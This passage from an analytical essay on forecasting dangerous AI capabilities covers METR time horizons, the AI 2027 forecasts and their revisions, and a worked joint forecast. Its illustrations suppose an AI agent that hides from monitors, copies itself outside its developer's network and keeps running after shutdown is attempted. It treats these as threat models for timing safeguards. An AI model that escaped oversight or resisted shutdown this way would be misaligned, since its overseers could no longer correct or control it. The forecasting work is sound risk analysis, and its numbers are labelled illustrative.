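| 3 times | 5.3 months | 8 months | 2.7 months | 5.3 months | 24 months | 18.7 months |

A general doubling of the pace halves both the wait and the warning time. If only checkable tasks speed up, the date when all the needed capabilities are in place does not change, and the warning time doubles from eight months to 16. A measured speed-up of 1.9 times on an index of checkable tasks is therefore compatible with the danger being either one year away or two years away.

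Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the techniques behind recent gains probably work best in coding and mathematics, where software can verify an answer. He also notes that Claude Mythos Preview was close to trend on the broader Epoch index despite its long time horizon. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch's. If so, Anthropic's index, on which METR found the acceleration, gives more weight to the work that improves fastest. The modest growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks also suggests that progress is uneven across kinds of work.

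However, models' awareness of being tested has grown during training aimed at other things, as a general ability would. Faster AI research also makes it easier to build training for neglected skills. Some, but not all, of the speed-up probably reaches the capabilities that are harder to check. If hacking progressed twice as fast as before and deception 1.2 times as fast, the joint date would be month 20 and the warning time would be 12 months.

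A forecaster who thinks a doubling is equally likely to be general or limited to checkable tasks should give month 12 and month 24 a 50% chance each, rather than forecast their average, month 18.

Hacking crosses its threshold in month 8 whether or not the speed-up is general, so an early crossing there would not show which case is real. The evidence has to come from deception, which by month 8 would be two thirds of the way to its threshold if the speed-up were general and one third if it were not. Tests that can distinguish those two levels would improve the forecast more than another measurement of hacking, but they are also the scarcest.

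Safeguards complicate this, since AI can also speed up the defenders' research. In the earlier example, a model was 20 points short of being able to hide from its monitors. Its ability rose 10 points a year and the threshold rose five, so it crossed the threshold in four years. If both rates double, it crosses in two years. If only the model's rate doubles, it crosses in 16 months. If only the monitors' rate doubles, the threshold rises as fast as the model's ability and the model never crosses it.

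## How one extrapolated trend can misdate arrival

Many forecasts of dangerous AI extend one trend, usually METR's time horizon for software tasks, until it reaches some threshold. The resulting date leaves out the other capabilities the danger requires. It also assumes that the benchmark's tasks are about as hard as the work involved in causing the harm, and that the trend continues at the same pace. An error in either assumption can make the date too early or too late.

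### Errors in both directions

Take capability A from the earlier worked example and suppose it is the software horizon, which at four months per doubling goes from 16 hours to its 160-hour threshold in about 13 months. If a forecaster reports month 13 as the date of the danger, these are the main ways to be wrong:

| What the forecaster missed | Example | When the danger arrives | Month 13 is |
|---|---|---|---|
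| Another required capability lags | C crosses its threshold in month 32 | Month 32 | 18 months too early |
| Real tasks are harder than the benchmark's | Horizons on real work are 33 times shorter | Month 33 | 20 months too early |
| The harm needs more reliability | 95% success instead of 50% | Month 33 | 20 months too early |
| The trend slows | The doubling time lengthens to seven months | Month 23 | 10 months too early |
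| The trend speeds up | Progress runs 1.9 times as fast, as METR found on Anthropic's index | Month 7 | 6 months too late |
| The threshold is lower | 40 hours is enough | Month 5 | 8 months too late |
| The tasks that matter are easier than the benchmark's | Horizons on easily checked work are 20 times longer | Already | 13 months too late |
| A pathway doesn't need the headline capability | Someone has already given the system the access it needs | Possibly already | Up to 13 months too late |

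The 95% row comes from extending METR's average curve beyond the success rates METR publishes. On that curve, raising the required success rate from 50% to 95% shortens the horizon about 32-fold.

The errors don't add up. Suppose real work is 33 times harder than the benchmark suggests and C also lags. A crosses in month 33 and C in month 32, so the original date is 20 months too early, not the 38 months their sum would give. If 40 hours is also enough, A crosses in month 25 and C is last again, so the date moves only from month 33 to month 32. A forecaster can't correct a headline date with one standard adjustment, because the size of each error depends on which capability arrives last.

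### AI 2027: extending the software horizon

In the scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI systems automate their own development during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the scenario's supporting research, estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". It defined this as an AI that can do the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times faster, and that runs efficiently enough for the company to support 30 copies per human research engineer with 5% of its computing power.

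Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's first method extends METR's 80% success horizon, starting from the 15 minutes METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland set the threshold at 10 years of human work and Jurkovic set it at six weeks. Lifland thought real projects of about six months would be long enough, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real ones and the people it timed were new to the code. His threshold therefore already includes a roughly 20-fold adjustment for the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

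They were unsure about the shape of the trend. Lifland gave 45% to a steady exponential, 45% to one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to one that slows down. The table shows what the first two shapes imply, counting from March 2025 and leaving out every other adjustment:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
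| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months, December 2028 | 29 months, August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months, April 2031 | 37 months, April 2028 |

The disagreement about the threshold shifts the arrival date by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only eight months if each doubling is shorter than the last. The shrinking doubling times never total more than 45 months (4.5 / 0.1), however many doublings there are, so the horizon would pass any threshold by December 2028. Assuming this trend therefore largely determines the date, whichever threshold is chosen.

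The model then adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. It also assumes AI will speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland's median from this method was August 2027, earlier than either date in his row of the table, and the assumed research speed-up accounts for most of the difference.

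### AI 2027: adding up the gaps

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks built by METR. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would average with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6, and a logistic curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 during 2026. They expected that an AI at that level would still need close supervision on real eight-hour tasks, so they listed the gaps between it and a superhuman coder and estimated how long each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch did the same.

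| Gap | Lifland, median months | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (time horizon) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

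The model adds the gaps, so no two can close at the same time. Lifland's longest gap is 18 months, so treating the gaps as parallel and counting only the longest would cut his total by more than half.

Adding the gaps gives the same date as the maximum rule if the forecaster measures each gap from when the previous capability crosses. In the earlier example, A, B and C cross in months 13.3, 25.3 and 31.7, so the gaps are 13.3, 12 and 6.4 months. They add up to 31.7, the latest of the three dates. Adding the three full waits instead would give about 70 months. Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone as the previous one plus something harder, and tried to estimate only the extra time it would take. For work without ready-made feedback, for example, Lifland first estimated the whole gap and then cut it by 50 to 90%, because an AI that had reached the earlier milestones would already have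 learned most of what it needed.

The method still tends to give later dates in one respect. In this model every gap takes some time, because each estimate is a distribution that stays above zero, whereas under the maximum rule a capability that is ready before the others adds nothing to the wait.

The simulation draws the gap sizes with a correlation of 0.7, because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too. Correlation changes the average of a maximum, but it leaves the average of a sum unchanged and widens its spread. If two gaps each have a standard deviation of 12 months, their sum has a standard deviation of 17 months if they are independent and 22 months at a correlation of 0.7. Many of the individual gaps are also very uncertain. For example, Lifland gave the cost and speed gap a 10% chance of taking longer than 48 months to close.

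The time horizon accounts for 18 of the 42.5 months in Lifland's forecast and 12.7 of the 74.6 in FutureSearch's. FutureSearch's forecasters expected a shorter wait than Lifland for long tasks but a much longer one for nearly everything else, so a forecast based on the horizon alone would have put their arrival date before Lifland's instead of after it.

Here are the median dates for the superhuman coder from both methods:

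| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the horizon, April 2025 | August 2027 | 2027 | None |
| Benchmark plus gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Extending the horizon, May 2025 revision | February 2029 | None | None |
| Benchmark plus gaps, May 2025 revision | March 2030 | None | None |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

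Counting the gaps moved Lifland's date 16 months later. One month after publication he revised the model, which added another 15 to 18 months, mostly because he allowed for research getting harder as the easy improvements run out. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a programming error. The code had overstated how much AI would speed up research along the way, which made the date about nine months too early. Correcting how the model treated research speed-ups therefore moved the date about as much as the choice between the two methods did.

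Both methods estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive, which is only one capability. In the AI 2027 scenario, it matters because it speeds up all later research, so progress on other capabilities accelerates from that date. A pathway that requires deceiving overseers could become possible some time after that date, or before it if its requirements are modest.

### The later model and its revisions

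In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with one model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its first milestone is an "automated coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model starts from METR's trend and slows it to account for slower growth in computing power and staff. It also speeds the trend up because AI helps with the research and each doubling takes less time than the last.

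With median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old horizon method, run the same way, gave January 2027 with shrinking doublings and September 2028 with steady ones. The AI Futures Project broke the five-year difference down as follows:

- about two years from smaller speed-ups by AI before the coder arrives
- about one year from slower growth in computing power and staff
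- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments need
- about one year from new estimates of other inputs, mainly those for the horizon trend

Only 0.6 years of the shift came from horizons growing more slowly than expected. The rest came from changes in the group's modelling.

The shape of the trend still mattered a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the group's authors, found that assuming a steady exponential trend delayed his forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. A steady exponential with the faster doubling time of about four months gave 2030. He also wondered whether an automated coder would require an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years, a range of about 10 doublings.

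The model also separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. An AI needs both to replace the researchers, so the model is a small example of a forecast that requires several capabilities. In the forecasts from around the turn of the year, Lifland expected an AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task about three years after the automated coder, while Kokotajlo expected it about one year after. They agreed on the model's structure but disagreed about how far research taste lags behind coding.

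The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates again in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo had also cut his required horizon from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and he based it on an impression of one model rather than a measurement of what automating a company takes.

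In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project called the uncertainty about the required horizon a huge weakness, so it added two other ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

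The threshold for uplift is clearer than the one for the horizon, but researchers know much less about current uplift than about the current horizon. If uplift is now 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest plausible value, the threshold is 44 months away. If it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the threshold is 13 months away.

The three anchors gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, also raised a possibility that matters for required sets: reliable alignment with people's aims and good judgement about what is true may turn out to be the bottleneck for the automated coder. If these two improve more slowly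 than technical skill and nothing else can substitute for them, the uplift trend will bend downwards as it approaches its target.

### How the forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. A later update, with more recent data and some changes of method, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The pace varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

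The horizon forecast is harder to grade because the published curve contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The forecast therefore looks roughly right against the corrected trajectory and too fast against the published one.

The corrected trajectory also predicted an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If the 40 hours reported from METR's November update is a 50% horizon, METR's average curve implies an 80% horizon of roughly eight hours, one-fifteenth of the prediction. Both inputs are rough, but the example shows why an early match is weak evidence for a forecast that assumes shrinking doubling times. Such a curve starts close to an ordinary exponential and rises above it later.

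Other forecasters have missed in the opposite direction. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by year's end would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40 (Cotra 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. The long-run trend would have raised the record to somewhat under 20 hours by December, so her forecast already allowed for faster recent growth.

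Within weeks of Cotra's forecast, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four of them reliably.

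So far the outcome lies between her two forecasts. Her first median was 0.7 doublings below the 40 hours reported in November, or about three months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Reaching 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months. METR also changed its task suite in between, so the new tasks may explain part of either difference.

Cotra expects time horizons to grow faster because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. A one-hour task, like fixing a bug, is almost impossible to split among several people because each step depends on the last. A month-long project splits fairly easily, and a project of several years nearly always consists of shorter pieces. If so, an AI that handles 80-hour tasks dependably might make progress on projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself, and horizons measured in one person's working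 time would rise sharply. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Even so, AI could reach a 1,000-hour threshold much sooner after an 80-hour one than the ratio suggests.

Forecasts of other measures show no consistent bias either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overestimated benchmark progress in 2025, but argues that, as a group, they should not change their views much as a result. Cotra also overestimated progress on most benchmarks that year but greatly underestimated revenue, expecting about $17 billion across three companies when the resolved figure was $30.5 billion.

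The group behind AI 2027 has published its own long-run record. The dates below, from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), are median dates for an AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental tasks:

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
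| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

By April 2026 both medians had moved about 1.5 years earlier. Kokotajlo's had moved more than two years later in the nine months before that. Any one of these dates will probably move by a year or two within months, and nobody can predict in which direction.

News coverage also erred by comparing 2027, which the group had considered the most likely year, with its later medians. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median. Some of the reported "delay" was therefore only the gap between the most likely year and the median.

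### Converting a gap into months

Naam's argument that horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than benchmarks suggest sounds like a refutation of these forecasts. In an exponential trend it is a delay, the time the real-work horizon needs to reach today's benchmark horizon. The earlier formula for the wait until a threshold gives its length:

| Gap between benchmark and real work | Doublings | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 6 months per doubling |
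|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 15-fold | 3.9 | 16 months | 23 months |
| 33-fold | 5.0 | 20 months | 30 months |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 27 months | 40 months |

The last row matters because Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario overstates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100, which he also converts to about seven doublings.

How much of the gap delays the forecast depends on whether the threshold is measured in a newcomer's hours or an experienced employee's. Naam accepts that up to a factor of 10 may come from METR having timed newcomers. If a threshold of 160 hours already means a newcomer's hours, that part of the gap is only a change of units, and the remaining 3.3-fold gap delays arrival by about seven months. If it means an experienced employee's hours, the full 20-month delay applies. In April 2025, Lifland's 10-year threshold already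 allowed for a 20-fold gap, so replacing his factor with Naam's would delay his date by less than one doubling time. Jurkovic's six-week threshold contained no comparable allowance, so his date would move back by the full five doubling times.

The delay is larger if real-work horizons also grow more slowly than benchmark horizons. Suppose the benchmark horizon at 80% success is nearly nine hours, the real-work horizon is 16 minutes, and the threshold is 160 hours. If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, it reaches the threshold in 17 months. The real-work horizon takes 37 months at the same rate, 55 months if it doubles every six months, and 74 months if it doubles every eight. In the eight-month case, the benchmark date is almost five years too early, and slower growth accounts for more of that error than the initial gap does.

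### A constant delay or a widening one

Naam argues that the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work is widening. He reasons that researchers can build cheap automatic tests only for tasks with a definite right answer, so benchmarks favour those tasks, and progress on them may not carry over to other work. His main evidence is the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks.

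Marcus adds that METR's best-known chart uses a 50% success threshold, while the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. Software engineers can also oversee projects for months or years, far longer than the suite's tasks take. He expects the trend to end, and compares extending it to seeing a baby double its weight in four months and predicting a trillion-pound adult. Energy or chips may run short, and current methods may not solve some problems.

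His point about reliability translates into a delay, as Naam's gap does. If the curve keeps its shape, requiring 95% success postpones the date by five doublings, or 20 months. The delay would be longer if success on long tasks improved while mistakes on short ones persisted. OpenAI's figures are consistent with that, since the 50% horizon grew while the 80% horizon barely moved. The argument about babies is right in principle, because the exponential has to end some time, but it gives no date, and the end could come before or after the exponential crosses a given threshold.

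Those who expect a constant delay think progress on messy work follows the same path as progress on tidy work, some months behind. The gaps method in AI 2027 takes this form, adding a number of months to a benchmark date. Lifland and Jurkovic report one attempt to measure the delay, using tasks that METR had sorted into messier and less messy ones. Among tasks under an hour, the best model of February 2025 succeeded on about 60% of the messier ones. Models had passed that level on the tidier ones in November 2023, 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the delay was seven months. Jurkovic trusted the seven-month figure more for this purpose, although it compares success rates of only about 10%. Both figures come from one snapshot of models, so they don't show whether the delay stays the same.

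A widening ratio does not settle the dispute in Naam's favour, because a constant delay also widens the ratio whenever the benchmark trend speeds up. Suppose real-work horizons trail benchmark horizons by exactly 20 months. While the benchmark horizon doubles every seven months, it is about seven times longer than the real-work horizon. If the benchmark's doubling time then falls to four months, the ratio climbs for 20 months until it reaches 32. Real-work horizons keep growing at the old rate during those months and speed up only afterwards.

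The two views can therefore be tested. METR's trend sped up around the start of 2024, so a 20-month delay implies that real-work horizons should have started growing faster in late 2025. OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October 2026, which fits the constant delay, but the 80% horizon does not fit it. Seven months of data from one company are not enough to decide between the two views, and a forecaster would do better to give each some probability than to choose one. If the harm can still occur after many failed attempts, the 50% figures are more relevant, and they support the earlier date.

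### Using the trend as an earliest date

A forecaster can use a headline trend to estimate a date within that trend's own domain, provided they state the success rate, the kind of task and the spread of doubling times. For example, METR's trend can give a range of dates for when models will complete half of the well-specified software tasks that take a newcomer a month. Any claim beyond that needs other evidence.

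Under the maximum rule, one extrapolated trend can also give an earliest date for the whole required set. Errors that make the headline date too early don't invalidate this bound, because if C lags or real work proves harder, the danger only comes later. Errors that make the date too late do invalidate it, so the forecaster has to use the lowest threshold that seems defensible and the fastest plausible doubling time, then subtract the months for which companies keep new models to themselves. The bound also holds only if every pathway to the danger needs the headline capability.

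Whether the result is useful depends on the threshold. An example calculation starts from a 40-hour horizon, uses METR's fastest doubling time of 89 days and allows three months for unreleased models. If every pathway needs at least 2,000 hours of autonomous work, about a year for one person, the danger is at least 13 months away. If 160 hours could be enough, the earliest date is about three months away. Planners would then have little time to prepare and could infer almost nothing about the most likely date.

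Such a bound can differ greatly from a forecast of the danger itself. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control by then. She thought the loss of control would come mainly through the automation of AI research. Her figures imply that even if AI research had been almost fully automated by December, the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control by then would have been at most about one in 20.

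## A joint forecast worked through with numbers

A forecaster can build a joint forecast in seven steps:

1. Name the harm and list the pathways to it.
2. Set a threshold for each capability and record how unsure it is.
3. Estimate a crossing date for each capability, with a spread.
4. Add a common pace that speeds up or slows down all the capabilities.
5. Combine the dates.
6. Report the result as probabilities by date.
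7. Update it when new measurements arrive.

The inputs below are invented, so the results illustrate the method and are not a prediction.

### The harm, its pathways and the thresholds

Suppose the harm is that an AI agent working inside its developer's network copies itself to outside machines and keeps running after the developer tries to shut it down. One way to do this, the judgement pathway, takes three capabilities. The agent has to finish long software projects unaided, break through ordinary network defences, and show judgement in messy tasks, such as choosing targets and timing when no test can show whether a choice was good. The pathway leaves out deception and situational awareness to keep the arithmetic short, and this omission can only make the forecast date earlier.

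Engineers would draw the pathways as a fault tree, a method from the nuclear industry that traces a system failure back to its causes through AND and OR gates (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). A required set corresponds to what *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls a minimal cut set, the smallest combination of component failures that causes the system to fail. Nuclear engineers know how their reactor is built, but researchers still dispute both the structure of the AI scenarios and the numbers.

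Each threshold should be a score on a named test, so that people can later agree whether a model has reached it. Few such thresholds exist. Stix and colleagues note in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that companies do not frame their thresholds for relevant capabilities in terms of loss of control. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum threshold for cyber capabilities but concedes that important quantitative uncertainties remain. It also separates inputs backed by outside evidence from those that are still priors, and a joint forecast should do the same. In this example, the software date would have the best evidence, the cyber date somewhat less, and the judgement date almost none.

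Doubt about a threshold belongs in the spread of the crossing date.

### Crossing dates and a common pace

The illustrative dates count months from today and follow normal distributions:

| Capability | Mean crossing date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Cyber | Month 15 | 5 months |
| Judgement in messy tasks | Month 30 | 10 months |

The common pace multiplies the figures in both columns. Progress has a 50% chance of keeping to the trend, which leaves the figures unchanged. It has a 25% chance of being slow, which multiplies them by 1.5, and a 25% chance of being fast, which multiplies them by 0.6. The fast pace is about 1.7 times the trend, a little below METR's central estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. That speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check.

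The three dates are independent once the pace is known, so an early date for one capability makes an early date for another more likely only because it suggests a fast pace.

### The chance that the set is complete within 24 months

For each pace, the forecaster measures how many standard deviations month 24 is from each capability's mean and looks up the probability in a normal table. At the slow pace, for example, judgement has a mean of 45 months and a standard deviation of 15. Month 24 is 1.4 standard deviations before the mean, which gives a probability of 8.1%. The forecaster then multiplies the three probabilities in each row and weights the result by the probability of that pace.

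| Pace | Probability of the pace | Software | Cyber | Judgement | All three | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 84.1% | 57.9% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Trend | 50% | 99.9% | 96.4% | 27.4% | 26.4% | 13.2% |
| Fast | 25% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 21.0% |
| Weighted total | | 96.0% | 87.7% | 36.8% | | 35.2% |

The illustrative chance that the judgement pathway is open within 24 months is about 35%.

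A forecaster who looked only at software would say 96%. The joint forecast is lower almost entirely because judgement has only a 37% chance of crossing its threshold in time. Judgement alone gives nearly the right answer because it is usually the last capability to arrive. It overstates the joint forecast by 1.5 percentage points, which are the futures in which judgement has crossed but software or cyber has not. About two thirds of that probability comes from the slow pace.

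Multiplying the three weighted totals (96.0%, 87.7% and 36.8%) gives 31%, which is too low. Multiplying is only correct if the capabilities are independent, but they tend to arrive early together. The fast pace has only a 25% chance but accounts for 60% of the joint forecast of 35%.

The spread of the judgement date is the weakest input. If its standard deviation were 15 months instead of 10, the chance for month 24 would rise only from 35% to 37%. The chance for month 12 would rise from 3.5% to 6%, which matters more to anyone worried about an early arrival.

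### A pathway that does not need judgement

Now suppose that an agent with strong enough hacking skills could escape so quickly that it would hardly need judgement. This brute-force pathway requires software capability and a harder cyber threshold. The example assumes that crossing the harder threshold always takes 1.8 times as long as crossing the ordinary one, which gives a mean crossing date of month 27 and a standard deviation of nine months. Any agent past the harder threshold is therefore past the ordinary one too.

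For each pace, the chance that at least one pathway is open is

software × [harder cyber + (ordinary cyber − harder cyber) × judgement]

At the trend pace, the joint probability is 0.999 × [0.369 + (0.964 − 0.369) × 0.274], or 53.2%. The part in brackets covers agents past the harder threshold, plus agents past only the ordinary one that also have judgement.

| Pace | Harder cyber threshold | Brute-force pathway open | Judgement pathway open | At least one open |
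|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 11.1% | 9.3% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Trend | 36.9% | 36.9% | 26.4% | 53.2% |
| Fast | 92.6% | 92.6% | 84.1% | 98.8% |
| Weighted total | 44.4% | 43.9% | 35.2% | 54.4% |

Including the brute-force pathway raises the illustrative chance from 35% to about 54% and moves the median date from month 29 to month 23. A forecaster who missed that pathway would put the median date six months too late, even with every other input right.

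Adding the two pathways' probabilities would give 79%, and treating the pathways as independent would give 64%. Both figures are too high because both pathways depend on software, cyber skill and the common pace.

### How a new measurement changes the forecast

Suppose software crosses its threshold in month 8, four months earlier than expected, and the forecaster learns nothing else. Software is in place by month 24 in most futures, so the early crossing matters mainly as evidence about the pace. Month 8 is 1.67 standard deviations early at the slow pace, one standard deviation early at the trend pace and a third of a standard deviation late at the fast pace. The heights of the three bell curves at month 8 are 0.017, 0.060 and 0.157. Multiplying them by the original probabilities of the paces gives 0.004, 0.030 and 0.039. These sum to 0.074 before rounding, of which the fast pace contributes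 0.039, so its probability rises from 25% to 53%. With the new weights, the chance that a pathway is open by month 24 is 75%.

The table shows the same calculation for other illustrative measurements. Each test result has a standard error of 10 months and is one standard deviation from the date expected at the trend pace.

| New measurement | Probability of the fast pace | Chance that a pathway is open by month 24 |
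|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 54% |
| Software crosses in month 8 | 53% | 75% |
| Software crosses in month 16 | Under 1% | 40% |
| A test dates the judgement crossing to month 20 | 39% | 73% |
| A test dates the judgement crossing to month 40 | 8% | 36% |
| A test dates the harder cyber crossing to month 18 | 38% | 77% |
| A test dates the harder cyber crossing to month 36 | 10% | 35% |

Seeing AI cross the software threshold changes the forecast about as much as the test results do, but the forecaster has to wait for that to happen. Researchers could run the tests now if they had good ones.

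If a year passes, neither pathway opens and the forecaster learns nothing else, the chance that one opens by month 24 falls only from 54% to 50%. The drop is small because the forecast gave only a 9% chance of a pathway opening in that year, though people who expected trouble that soon may feel more reassured.

### Which measurement is worth most

A forecaster can compare measurements by how far each would move the forecast on average. For example, measuring the judgement pathway alone would show whether judgement crosses by month 24. There is a 37% chance that it does, which would raise the forecast from 35% to 96%, and a 63% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the forecast to zero. The average change is 0.37 × 61 + 0.63 × 35, or about 45 percentage points.

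| What the forecaster learns exactly | Average change, judgement pathway only | Average change, both pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Software date | 18 points | 18 points |
| Cyber dates | 18 points | 40 points |
| Judgement date | 45 points | 30 points |
| Common pace | 24 points | 22 points |

If the forecast includes only the judgement pathway, the judgement date is by far the most useful date to learn. Adding the brute-force pathway makes the cyber dates more useful, because very strong hacking skill would be enough even if judgement lagged. A forecaster should therefore list the pathways before deciding what to measure. No real test would reveal an exact date, so these figures are upper limits on a test's value, and they should also be divided by what each test costs.

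Experts can help find informative measurements that nobody has built yet. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. Other forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their view on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Only eight people made the estimates, so the factor of nine is rough, but it suggests that there are better questions to track than the ones people track now.

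A finding about a whole set of capabilities may also help people who disagree about AI risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress did not produce a plausible set of such capabilities.

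The capability most worth measuring may differ from the best one to guard against. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes bottleneck analysis, a way to find the stage in a causal chain where an intervention would disrupt the whole process. Here that stage is long software work. Both pathways include it, so limiting how long agents may work unattended could block both, even though the software date is among the least informative in the table.

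### What to report

The main result is a probability for each date. The software column shows what the headline trend alone would suggest.

| Months from now | Software alone | Judgement pathway | Either pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 53% | 4% | 9% |
| 18 | 84% | 17% | 32% |
| 24 | 96% | 35% | 54% |
| 30 | 99% | 53% | 73% |
| 36 | Nearly 100% | 68% | 86% |
| 48 | Nearly 100% | 88% | 97% |

The illustrative 10th percentile for either pathway is month 12, the median is month 23 and the 90th percentile is month 39.

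The report should also give the chance that each capability is the last to arrive. On the judgement pathway, judgement has a 90% chance of arriving last, cyber 8% and software 2%. These chances are the same at every pace, because the pace stretches or shrinks all the dates equally without changing their order. Across both pathways, the brute-force pathway opens first in nearly 60% of futures.

Warning time is the third thing to report. On the judgement pathway, the average gap between the first crossing and the last is 20 months at the trend pace, 12 at the fast pace and 30 at the slow pace. If either pathway is enough, the average time from the first crossing to the danger falls to 13 months at the trend pace and eight at the fast pace. A forecast that misses a pathway therefore dates the danger too late and overstates the warning time.

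Developers already have a place to publish such a forecast. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample document based on the EU Code of Practice, includes loss of control among its risk categories and has the developer estimate when it may reach higher risk tiers. But in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues list the lack of uncertainty estimates for future capabilities among the main gaps in the evidence. They add that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, which makes it hard to tell when a threshold has been crossed even if everyone agrees where it is.

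### When safeguards have to be ready

Suppose a safeguard, such as a new monitoring system, takes nine months to build. If the developer aims to finish it by the median date, month 23, work can start in month 14, but there is a 50% chance the danger arrives first. If the developer aims for the 10th percentile, month 12, work has to start in month 3 and the chance of being late is 10%. If the safeguard took a year to build, work would have to start now to finish by month 12.

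How early to aim depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let E be the cost of having the safeguard ready one month too early and L the cost of having it ready one month too late. Moving the finishing date a month later saves E if the danger has not yet arrived and costs L if it has. The two balance when

chance that the danger has already arrived = E / (E + L)

If a month of exposure is nine times as bad as a month of unnecessary protection, the best target is the 10th percentile. If it is three times as bad, the best target is the 25th percentile, which is about month 16. The median is right only if both mistakes are equally bad, and few people would claim they are when the danger is loss of control.

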